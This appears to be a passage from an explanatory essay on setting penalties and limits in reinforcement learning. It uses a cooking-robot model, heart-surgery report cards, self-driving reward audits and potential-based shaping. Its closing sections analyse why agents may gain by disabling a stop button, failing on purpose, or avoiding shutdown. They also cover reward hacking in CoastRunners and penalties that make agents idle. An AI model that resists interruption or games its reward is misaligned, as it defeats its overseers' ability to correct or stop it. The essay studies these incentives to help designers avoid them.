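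| Nothing | 2 − 0.0001 × 6,000 = 1.4 | Cooks carefully |
| The penalty is 24,000 | 2 − 0.0001 × 24,000 = −0.4 | Idles |
| The robot pays for fires it didn't cause, with a chance of 0.0003 | 2 − 0.0004 × 6,000 = −0.4 | Idles |
| The robot thinks its own chance is 0.0004 | 2 − 0.0004 × 6,000 = −0.4 | Idles |
| The robot dislikes risk | 2 − 0.6 − 1.8 = −0.4 | Idles |

As a penalty rises above the harm, it often leads to too much care before it leads to idling. In the earlier example, where a fire would do 500 points of damage, fast cooking is best, at 2.5 points an hour. With a penalty of 1,000, twice the harm, the robot still cooks fast. At 5,000, it cooks carefully and the household loses 4.4 points a day. At 24,000, it idles and the household loses 20 points a day. Shavell's survey likewise finds that when people must always pay for accidents, charging them more than the harm leads to too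 much care and too little activity.

A penalty above the harm can still be right if the agent sometimes escapes it. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the household penalises only a quarter of the robot's fires, a penalty of 24,000 averages 6,000 per fire, and the robot cooks carefully. When only detected events are penalised, an agent can also lower its expected penalty by making events harder to detect, which doesn't reduce the harm.

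Even with a correct penalty, an agent will avoid a task too much if its reward leaves out the harm from idling. Suppose a fire would do 24,000 points of damage and the penalty is also 24,000, but the household loses 1 point for each idle hour because it has to pay for outside help. Careful cooking is worth −0.4 points an hour and idling −1, so the household wants the robot to cook. But the robot's hourly reward is −0.4 for cooking and 0 for idling, so it idles, and the household loses 4.8 points a day compared with cooking. If the designer deducted 1 point for each idle hour, the robot would cook as long as the fire penalty was below 30,000. This deduction works because the robot's day always lasts eight hours. Li and Shi advise against penalising unproductive steps in general, because an agent can avoid the penalty by taking no steps.

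By Shavell's result, penalizing a robot for every fire, however careful it was, does not make it withdraw too much if the penalty equals the harm. The alternative is to exempt careful cooking, like a negligence rule in law, under which people pay only if they took too little care. Shavell shows that such a rule leads to the right care but too much activity, since people ignore the accidents that still happen when they are careful. If a fire would do damage worth 24,000 points and the household loses nothing when the robot is idle, an exempt robot still cooks carefully because it earns 2 points an hour, while the household loses an average of 0.4 points an hour.

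The exemption is useful when the penalty is too large. In the table's second row, a robot exempt from the penalty when it cooks carefully would cook carefully, which is the right plan. But the designer would have to observe how carefully the robot cooked. Shavell notes that if courts make mistakes in assessing care, people tend to take too much care to make sure they escape liability.

A penalty that applies regardless of care does cause trouble if it covers events the agent had nothing to do with. In the table's third row, faulty wiring starts a fire with a chance of 0.0003 an hour, and the robot is penalized only if it is working at the time, so it can avoid this penalty by idling. If it were penalized for wiring fires while idle too, every option would lose the same 1.8 points an hour, and the robot would go back to careful cooking.

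An agent that overestimates the chance of a penalty also avoids too much. The robot multiplies the chance by the penalty, so a fourfold error in either has the same effect on the expected penalty. In one of Shavell's examples, restaurants take proper precautions, but customers who overestimate the remaining risk of food poisoning buy too few meals. An agent that learns by trial and error can misjudge the chance of a rare event because it has seen few cases. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained under a very tight limit on safety violations ended up not moving at all, and attributes this to heavy penalties early in training.

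The last row of the table assumes that the robot subtracts 0.0005 times the variance of its reward, as well as the expected loss. For careful cooking, the variance is about 0.0001 × 6,000² = 3,600 an hour, so the robot subtracts 1.8 points for risk in addition to the expected loss of 0.6. A 6-point penalty with a chance of 0.1 would have the same expected loss, but the robot would subtract less than 0.002 points for risk. So a rare, heavy penalty deters an agent that dislikes risk much more than a frequent, light one with the same average.

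This extra caution is not excessive if the household dislikes the risk just as much and the penalty doesn't already include that dislike. If the penalty does include it, the robot counts it twice. Shavell finds that when injurers dislike risk and can't buy insurance, the best level of liability is below the harm, partly because bearing risk makes them worse off. A designer has less reason to spare a robot from risk, but a lower penalty can still correct its behaviour. This robot cooks carefully at any penalty between about 800 and 5,400.

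### Surgeons and report cards

Heart surgeons face a similar choice between taking care and withdrawing. Coronary bypass surgery reroutes blood around blocked arteries. Some patients die however careful the surgeon is, so a surgeon can be sure of avoiding such a death only by declining to operate. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for the operation, adjusted for patients' recorded risks, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

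Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied whether these "report cards" led hospitals and surgeons to avoid very sick patients. They give three reasons to expect this:

- Doctors may see dangers that the risk adjustment misses.
- Weaker surgeons are harder to tell from better ones if they treat only fairly healthy patients.
- Surgeons who dislike risk may fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation, a loss that equally good luck would not make up for.

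The report cards also left out patients who never had the operation. If a surgeon turned away a patient who then died, the death did not affect the surgeon's score. This is like leaving the penalty for idling out of the robot's reward.

The death rate among bypass patients falls when care improves, but it also falls when surgeons turn away the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues therefore also studied people admitted to hospital with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to select these patients. The data came from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly, and covered about 1.8 million heart-attack patients and almost a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and measured how sick patients had been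 by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5% healthier on these measures, relative to patients elsewhere. Heart-attack patients showed no such change. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

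The sicker heart-attack patients, who had been in hospital that year, did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points; the average rate for all heart-attack patients was around 9%. The evidence on deaths is less clear. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and didn't change significantly in the other. These patients also had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, although the report cards didn't cover that procedure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have become more cautious about invasive treatment of sick patients in general.

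Some of the sorting may have been useful, since teaching hospitals took on a larger share of the sickest patients. But spending rose and sicker patients' outcomes worsened, so Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run.

Earlier studies by Hannan, Peterson and their colleagues credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they too found that deaths within a year had fallen, by about one percentage point, but they attribute this to healthier patients rather than better surgery. Their results for heart-attack patients support this explanation, though surgery may have improved somewhat too. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, also includes a study of Cleveland, where hospitals took part in a reporting programme but death rates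 fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

It is harder to show that surgeons did the selecting. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients choose hospitals and surgeons while surgeons choose patients. Patients moving between hospitals in the same state can't explain the whole result, because that would not make the state's bypass patients healthier as a group. But some very sick patients may have read the report cards and decided against surgery themselves.

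Dranove and colleagues also warn that they studied at most the first four years of the programmes, and that surgeons might improve their skills over a longer period. Their method assumes that, without the programmes, New York and Pennsylvania would have followed the same trends as other states. When they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, they still found a shift towards healthier bypass patients and worse outcomes for sicker ones, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

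Surveys of surgeons give more direct evidence of their motives. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, calls avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. It reports that 66% of heart surgeons in one New York survey said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. New York published results for bypass surgery but not for torn aorta repairs. The comparison is imperfect because a torn aorta is an emergency, and refusing to operate may seem much worse.

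Similar patterns appear in other treatments. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* reports that patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood received mechanical support less often in states with public reporting, and more of them died in hospital. But the difference in deaths was not significant among those who had also had a heart attack.

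Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards might work better if they covered everyone with a given illness instead of only those who had a given operation. A hospital would then have less to gain by refusing to operate, because the patient would count towards its results either way.

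## Choosing the size of a penalty, or setting a limit instead

If the penalty for a fire equals the damage and the rest of the reward is right, the robot takes the right amount of care. But a designer may be unable to estimate the damage, or may want fires to be as unlikely as possible regardless of the damage. In the fire model, the robot is least likely to start a fire when it stays idle, but then it does no cooking. If careful cooking isn't an option, any penalty above 5,000 makes the robot idle.

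### The smallest penalty that is large enough

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that have to finish their task. It looks for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise the chance of a harmful event, whatever its other rewards are. In this setting, every episode ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. An agent that never finished would accumulate unlimited negative reward, so it can't escape the penalty by idling forever.

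In the simplest example, the agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and it loses 1 point per step. If its moves always work, it loses 1 point by going to the unsafe state and 2 by going to the goal. An optimal agent therefore goes to the unsafe state unless it would lose more than 2 points by doing so.

Moves that sometimes fail make the calculation harder, and for this Nangue Tasse and colleagues define two quantities:

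- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
- The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

C has to exclude pairs that are equally safe, because otherwise it would be zero wherever the agent had two safe routes. C describes a whole environment, whereas controllability in the robot's kitchen meant being able to reduce the risk of one task while still doing it.

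If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max per step, the proposed penalty is

(R_max − R_min)·D/C,

or −R_min if that is larger. Roughly, switching to a safer policy can cost the agent at most (R_max − R_min)·D in other rewards, and it lowers the chance of the event by at least C. The penalty is large enough if the second effect always outweighs the first. The robot's choice between fast and careful cooking worked the same way, with the lost reward divided by the reduction in risk.

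The 2023 paper claims that this bound is exact, so that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. Its own example contradicts this. Suppose the agent's first move goes the wrong way with probability 0.25, and its second move leaves it in place with the same probability. Then D is 2 and C is 0.5, so the formula gives a penalty of 4. But comparing the two routes directly shows that the agent prefers the safer one at any penalty above about 2.33. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient here, but not the smallest that works. In a later poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only that D and C bound the Minmax penalty. They also report that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on large problems.

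### Letting the agent learn its penalty

Since D and C are hard to measure, the agent in the 2023 paper estimates the penalty from what it learns about the task. The designer only marks which states are unsafe. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the return the agent expects from there. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives a penalty equal to the difference between those two values, or to its worst ordinary reward if that is a larger penalty.

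This method treats C as 1. In a noisy environment, accidents lower the agent's value estimates, which widens the difference and raises the penalty. This loop could overshoot if the agent can reach a state from which it is certain to fail, because each increase in the penalty lowers that state's value, which increases the penalty again.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid with a goal worth 1 point, a deduction of 0.1 per step and a patch of lava. A random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The researchers also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a low failure rate without the longest training times, and it grew when the researchers made the agent's moves less reliable.

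In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. The researchers compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm that received a penalty of 1 for a collision, and with two algorithms designed to respect a limit on collisions, which was set to zero. Across 10 training runs, the robot still collided fairly often on average under all three comparison methods. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions, and the robot still learned to reach the goal, although it earned less reward because it took longer routes.

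The advantage was less clear in the original version of this task, where a collision doesn't end the episode. The agent with the learned penalty still had fewer collisions than the others, but it struggled to earn reward. The theory assumes that a failure ends the episode, which isn't true in this version or in the robot's kitchen, where the day continues after a fire.

Slower learning is the only drawback of setting the penalty too high that these experiments measure, because they treat any safer policy as better. A household would also count the lost cooking as a drawback. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its agents are very risk-averse, and suggests scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, since breaking a vase is not as bad as hitting a baby. But somebody then has to choose the scale, which again means deciding how much weight to give each harm.

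In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present a later version that uses only the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. They emphasise that it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### What crash rate does a reward imply?

A designer who has already chosen a penalty can check it by working out how much risk it makes worthwhile. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues do this for published rewards used to train self-driving cars. They compare three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. They then find the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

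G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

One of these rewards is for crossing an intersection where the car's view may be blocked. The car gains 1 point for getting across, and loses 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that stays parked waits out the 20-second time limit.

| Trip | Time cost | Outcome | Return |
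|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835. At that value, the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving is as good as staying parked when the car crashes once every 0.11 km. Any car that crashes less often does better by driving.

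Knox and colleagues could make the comparison for nine published rewards. Seven of them rank the trip that ends in a crash above staying parked. One of these gives a point for each metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 501 points, while a parked car earns none. The most cautious of the nine makes driving worthwhile at one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for a crash in this case, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is the figure that leads to 1.02 km.)

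For comparison, they estimate how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. Even the most cautious reward would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine rewards comes from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. Comparing a blind intersection with an average kilometre of road is also harsh, because intersections are more dangerous, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

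By the same arithmetic, if the drunk teenagers travel about 2,000 km between collisions, the penalty in the intersection task would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10 to require even their level of safety.

If the penalty for crashing is high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it is better not to drive, and then never improve. This is one reason to set penalties low. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. In practice, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A penalty chosen this way depends on how well a particular agent drove, and may poorly reflect how bad a crash is.

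### Setting a limit

Instead of pricing each fire, the household could decide how many fires it will tolerate. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected return J(π) while keeping the expected number of events N(π) at or below a limit d. A common way to solve it is to introduce a number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and look for a policy that maximises

J(π) − λ(N(π) − d).

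For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so λ acts as a penalty for each event. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, because the training program raises it while there are more events than the limit allows and lowers it while there are fewer.

Suppose the robot can't cook carefully, and the household allows an average of 0.0006 fires per hour. Cooking causes 0.001 fires an hour and tidying 0.0002, so splitting the time evenly meets the limit exactly. The robot cooks for four hours and tidies for four, earning 16 points. An extra hour of cooking in place of tidying would earn 2 more points and cause 0.0008 more fires. The multiplier is therefore 2/0.0008 = 2,500 points per fire.

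Replacing the limit with a penalty of 2,500 points for each fire doesn't work, and the table shows why.

| Fixed penalty | Cooking, points per hour | Tidying, points per hour | Best plan | Fires per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Cook all day | 0.001 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any division of the day | 0.0002 to 0.001 |
| 2,600 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Tidy all day | 0.0002 |

At a penalty of 2,500, the robot is indifferent between the tasks, so an even split is one of its best plans, but so is cooking all day, which breaks the limit. No fixed penalty makes the even split the single best plan. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the same point about bounded-risk problems in general. At the critical penalty, safe and unsafe actions have equal value, so the reward doesn't determine how often the agent should choose each. The best policy under such a limit is usually a random mixture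 of the two, so a robot that could do only one task a day would have to choose it by a coin toss.

For the same reason, a multiplier that the program keeps adjusting may never settle on one value. Below 2,500 the robot cooks all day, so the multiplier rises, and above 2,500 the robot tidies all day, so the multiplier falls. The average over many days can meet the limit, but the policy in use on any one day doesn't meet it.

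A fixed penalty does better in two other cases. If returns diminish, it can lead the agent to a particular division of time, as when a penalty of 750 made the robot cook for exactly four hours. If the limit is zero and the agent can meet it, *Safe Value Functions* shows that a large enough penalty makes every best policy stay safe, without randomising.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from a fixed set of data and must keep their total cost within a limit. They pose this as a minimax problem, in which one part of the calculation maximises an objective while another minimises it. They prove that their method finds a policy close to the best one if the learning algorithm it relies on is accurate enough.

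### What the designer has to know

To set the penalty for a fire, the designer has to know how bad a fire is in the same units as the other rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, and were surprised by how many effects of driving already have a financial value. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If the penalty is right, the designer doesn't need to know how likely fires are or how well the robot can prevent them, as long as the robot can work this out.

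Setting a limit doesn't require putting a value on the harm, but choosing a sensible one still requires some idea of what the robot can achieve and what the activity is worth. Once the limit is set, the robot has no reason to stay below it. Suppose careful cooking is available again and the limit is still 0.0006. The robot earns the most by cooking fast for about 4.4 hours and carefully for the other 3.6, which brings it exactly to the limit. If a fire would do 6,000 points of damage, the household loses 8.4 points a day on average. It would gain 11.2 if the robot cooked carefully all day.

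The two rules also lead to different behavior when conditions change. Suppose careful cooking is not available, a fire would do 500 points of damage, and a faulty stove doubles the risk from cooking to 0.002. With a penalty of 500, cooking is still worth 2 points an hour and tidying 0.9, so the robot keeps cooking all day. This is right for the household, even though the expected number of fires doubles. Under the limit, the robot cuts its cooking from four hours to about 1.8. If the designer knows how much damage a fire would do, the penalty works better. If the designer is only guessing, the household may prefer the limit, because it then knows how many fires to expect.

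Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.0002 fires an hour, but faulty wiring causes 0.0003 whatever the robot does. The multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 5,000 the robot idles. The household then loses all the robot's work and still has more fires than it allowed. With a fixed penalty for each fire, the wiring fires would not change the robot's plan. A designer who uses a limit should therefore check that some acceptable policy meets it, or cap the multiplier.

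The rate of a rare event is also hard to measure. At the limit of 0.0006 fires an hour, the household can expect about one fire every 208 days. A robot that cooks all day breaks the limit, but it has a 37% chance of getting through 125 days without a fire. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0006, the household would need about 625 days without a fire. A multiplier that changes in response to actual fires would therefore fall most of the time and jump after each fire.

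The household could calculate the risk of fire from a model of the kitchen, or limit something more common than fires, such as the time the stove is on with nobody nearby. The first approach depends on an accurate model. The second uses a proxy, so the robot may stay within the limit without making fires less likely. A penalty doesn't avoid the problem if the robot has to learn the risk from experience, but the household can at least set it before the first fire.

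### Strict thresholds and flexible trade-offs

A threshold can also determine when an agent moves from one priority to the next. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that compare policies on the most important objective first, but ignore any improvement beyond a threshold. If two policies both meet the threshold, the agent compares them on the next objective. With a threshold of 0.0006 fires an hour, the robot would again choose four hours of each task. If it couldn't reach the threshold, it would minimise fires and disregard its points, as it did when the multiplier kept rising.

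In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compare such a rule with a more flexible one on BreakableBottles, a test problem in which an agent must do a job with as few side effects as possible. The agent with the strict rule first met a safety threshold and only then improved its performance. The flexible agent considered both throughout, but large losses counted exponentially more and further gains counted less and less. It solved the problem faster. An agent using one version of the flexible rule learned faster than the strict agent on three of the four such problems tested.

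This was a toy problem, and faster learning doesn't show that the flexible agent would be safer elsewhere. In a later journal paper, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe their rule more cautiously, as useful for avoiding problems that sometimes occur with thresholds.

The robot's day shows another advantage of letting the penalty per fire rise with the risk. Suppose the robot loses k·f² points an hour, where f is its average number of fires per hour over the day and k is about 2.08 million. Its best plan is to cook for four hours and tidy for four. At that split, a small increase in risk adds to the penalty at a rate of exactly 2,500 points per fire. The rate is higher if the robot cooks longer and lower if it cooks less. This makes the even split the only best plan, which no fixed penalty could do. As with Tchebycheff scalarisation, the drawback is that the total is no longer a sum of hourly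 rewards.

The designer still has to choose k, and Smith and colleagues list this kind of calibration as an unsolved problem. If the scores are on badly matched scales, one objective can dominate the rest. With many objectives and a very cautious rule, the agent might never act, though they suggest this could be a good time for it to ask a person what to do. One reader objected that any fixed rule for combining scores amounts to a single, more complicated objective. In the reader's view, the benefit of separate scores is that people can inspect them and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

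### Blocking the action

A designer can prevent a dangerous action instead of discouraging it. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) place a person, or a program written by one, between the agent and its environment to check each action before it takes effect. If the action is forbidden, the agent stays where it is and receives a low reward.

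In one example, an agent crossing a grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a blocker stops it and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to try again, although it receives no signal that a person intervened. The size of this penalty affects how quickly the agent learns, but safety doesn't depend on it as long as the blocker works.

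The blocker has to recognise a bad action in advance, but its estimates don't have to be exact. Suppose it estimates every action's value to within β points. If it blocks only actions that it rates more than 2β below the highest-rated one, it never blocks the truly best action, and any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best.

Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the agent's total loss, but their proof covers only one mistake at a time, and small mistakes can add up. In the original example, with no fires, the robot earns 3 points an hour for cooking and 1 for tidying. With β = 0.5, the blocker might allow tidying, since an hour of it earns only 2 points less than cooking. A robot that tidied all day would make this mistake eight times and lose 16 points.

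Blocking works best when a particular action causes the harm, such as stepping into lava. It suits kitchen fires less well, because no single hour of cooking is clearly the dangerous one, and blocking every risky hour would end cooking altogether. But if the household can tell fast cooking from careful cooking, it can block only the fast kind. The robot then cooks carefully all day without any penalty for fires, which is the right plan if a fire would do 6,000 points of damage. At 24,000 points, the household would be better off if the robot did nothing, and somebody would have to notice this and block careful cooking and tidying too.

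## Ending early, staying on and avoiding interruption

So far, the robot's day has always lasted eight hours, so a designer could add a constant to every hour's reward without changing the best plan. Many agents can change how long their episodes last by finishing early, failing early or preventing somebody from switching them off. For such an agent, adding a constant to every step's reward creates an incentive to prolong the episode if the constant is positive, or to end it sooner if the constant is negative.

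### How a constant changes the best plan

Suppose an agent has at most 100 steps. It can reach a goal worth 10 points in 20 steps, or fail immediately and lose 5 points. Either event ends the episode. The designer then adds the same reward to every step.

| Reward per step | Fail at once | Reach the goal at step 20 | Reach the goal at step 100 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −10 | −90 | Fail at once |
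| 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 | Reach the goal at any time |
| +1 | −5 | 30 | 110 | Delay the goal to the last step |

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes the total for an episode of T steps by cT points, and here the agent chooses T. If c is −1, the agent loses 20 points walking to the goal and gains only 10 for reaching it, so it loses fewer points by failing. If c is +1, the agent gains 80 points by waiting near the goal until the end.

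Walking to the goal earns more total reward than failing if 20c + 10 > −5, so c must be above −0.75. If c is zero, the agent has no reason to hurry, so a designer who wants it to go straight to the goal needs a value between −0.75 and 0. If the goal were 40 steps away, the lower limit would be −0.375. A value of c that works well for a nearby goal can therefore make the agent give up on a distant one.

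The designer can make the constant harmless by also applying it to the steps the agent doesn't use. At −1 a step, every plan then loses 100 points. Reaching the goal scores −90 and failing scores −105, so the goal is 15 points better, as it was without the constant.

Simulated robotics tasks often include a positive constant in the reward, as a bonus for each step in which the agent hasn't fallen over. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward. One agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. The bonus may not be the only cause, because that agent also couldn't tell how much time it had left, which made its training unstable.

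Discounting also favors finishing early. If an agent earns a reward only when it succeeds, each extra step multiplies that reward by γ. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax" on multi-turn language-model agents, and reports that discounting shortened their runs at all three levels of task difficulty. In the 100-step example, a discount can't make an agent fail on purpose, because the goal always keeps some positive value, but it can make a quick, unreliable attempt worth more than a slow, careful one.

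*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the effect deliberately. Language models trained on mathematics problems with a discount gave shorter answers than models trained without one, and were about as accurate. Accuracy was similar partly because the researchers considered only discounts that hadn't lowered it in training, then picked the one that gave the shortest answers. They warn that too strong a discount favours short answers even when they are less likely to be correct.

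### When a learning algorithm counts the end as zero

A learning algorithm can introduce a similar distortion even when the designer has chosen the rewards well. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by adding the reward just observed to their estimate for the next situation, which is called bootstrapping. When an episode ends, there is no next situation, so the algorithm adds zero. Zero is correct if the task itself is over, but it can be badly wrong if the training program cut the episode short to save time or keep a robot safe.

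Suppose technicians stop a training run whenever the robot gets too close to the stairs, and the algorithm records the value of stopping as 0. If the robot loses 1 point per time step and had 15 time steps of work left, the true value was −15, so approaching the stairs looks 15 points better than it is. If the robot earns 1 point per time step, approaching the stairs looks 15 points worse than it is. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the stairs should therefore give that ending an explicit value lower than anything the robot could expect from carrying on.

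Pardo and colleagues study what happens when a time limit ends the episode. They recommend one of two fixes, depending on whether the limit is part of the task:

- If the limit is real, the agent should observe how much time it has left.
- If the limit exists only in training, the algorithm should keep adding its estimate for the last situation instead of zero. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

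They compared the fixes on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for staying put, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent with neither fix always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. It couldn't distinguish its first step from its last, so its estimates averaged over cases where more reward could follow and cases where none could. An agent that knew the time left walked to a goal only if it could reach it in time. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best plan if the task won't be stopped early.

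Knowing the deadline can also change how much risk an agent takes. In another of their tests, a car in a queue earns 1 point for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it crashes and the episode ends. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and overtaking leaves it where it is the remaining 10% of the time. With one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. The trained agent that knew the time learned to adjust its risk in this way.

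On Hopper, the agent that knew the time learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance. This is sensible if the episode really ends there, but the robot would fall over if it continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The method depends on accurate estimates of what comes after the time limit, so the agent must have explored those situations in other episodes.

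Neither fix would help the agent that fails on purpose to escape a reward of −1 per step, because the problem is in the rewards themselves. Its failure really does end the episode, so zero is the correct value for what follows.

### Rewards for progress that cancel out

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a long time to find it, so designers often add rewards for progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing the best policy. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

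F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate terms cancel, because each situation's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The agent can't choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only Φ(s₀) remains, and every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

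The ending is easy to get wrong. In the 100-step example with no step reward or discount, suppose the potential is 20 minus the distance to the goal. The agent then gains 1 point for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away. If there is also an exit worth 12 points, five steps in the opposite direction, the agent should choose it over the goal, which is worth 10.

| | Reward for arriving | Extra reward if the final potential is zero | Extra reward if the designer forgets this |
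|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Exit | 12 | 0 | −5 |

If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent scores 30 at the goal and 7 at the exit, so it wrongly chooses the goal. Under the correct rule, the last step onto the goal deducts 19 points, which makes the totals cancel. The rule also applies to failures and to time limits that are part of the task.

The same idea explains some reward hacking. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple version of the CoastRunners boat race, in which a boat earns 3 points whenever it moves clockwise onto a marked square. The agents learned to step back and forth over one square. Leike and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't have the potential-based form. If it did, stepping back would lose the points that stepping forward had earned. But a full lap also brings the boat back to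 where it started, so a potential based only on position would give no net reward for a lap. The designer would still need a separate reward for each completed lap.

### Interruption as an unwritten penalty

Suppose the household may stop the robot partway through the day. Stopping carries no penalty, but the robot loses the reward it would have received afterwards. If q is the chance of an interruption and V is the expected reward still to come, the robot loses qV points on average. It likewise loses pL points on average from a fire with chance p and penalty L, so it has the same kind of reason to avoid interruptions as to avoid fires.

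Suppose there is a 10% chance that the household will press the robot's stop button at noon, with four hours left. A robot that spends its afternoons cooking would lose 12 points if stopped, so its expected loss is 1.2 points. A robot that tidies would lose 4 points, so its expected loss is 0.4. If disabling the button reduced the robot's reward by 1 point, only the cooking robot would gain by doing so. Raising the reward for a task can therefore give an agent a reason to avoid interruption, even if the designer changes nothing about the button.

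The robot also has a stronger motive to avoid interruption near the end of a job if it receives the whole reward on completion rather than gradually. Suppose a banquet is worth 10 points. An interruption in the final hour could lose the robot all 10 if they come on completion, but only 2 if it earns them at 2 points an hour.

If the reward still to come is negative, the agent has a motive to end early instead of staying on. A robot that loses a point every hour would gain by getting the household to stop it, for the same reason that the agent in the 100-step example failed on purpose. The compensation payments described earlier are meant to make the difference in reward between continuing and being stopped exactly zero.

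*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a general argument that many reward functions favour staying on. It starts from a reward function under which shutting down is the best choice, so the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could have kept returning to. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of those states produces a function under which the agent avoids shutdown, and each state gives a different swap. Functions that favour staying on can therefore greatly outnumber those that favour shutdown, though this count doesn't show how often training produces either kind.

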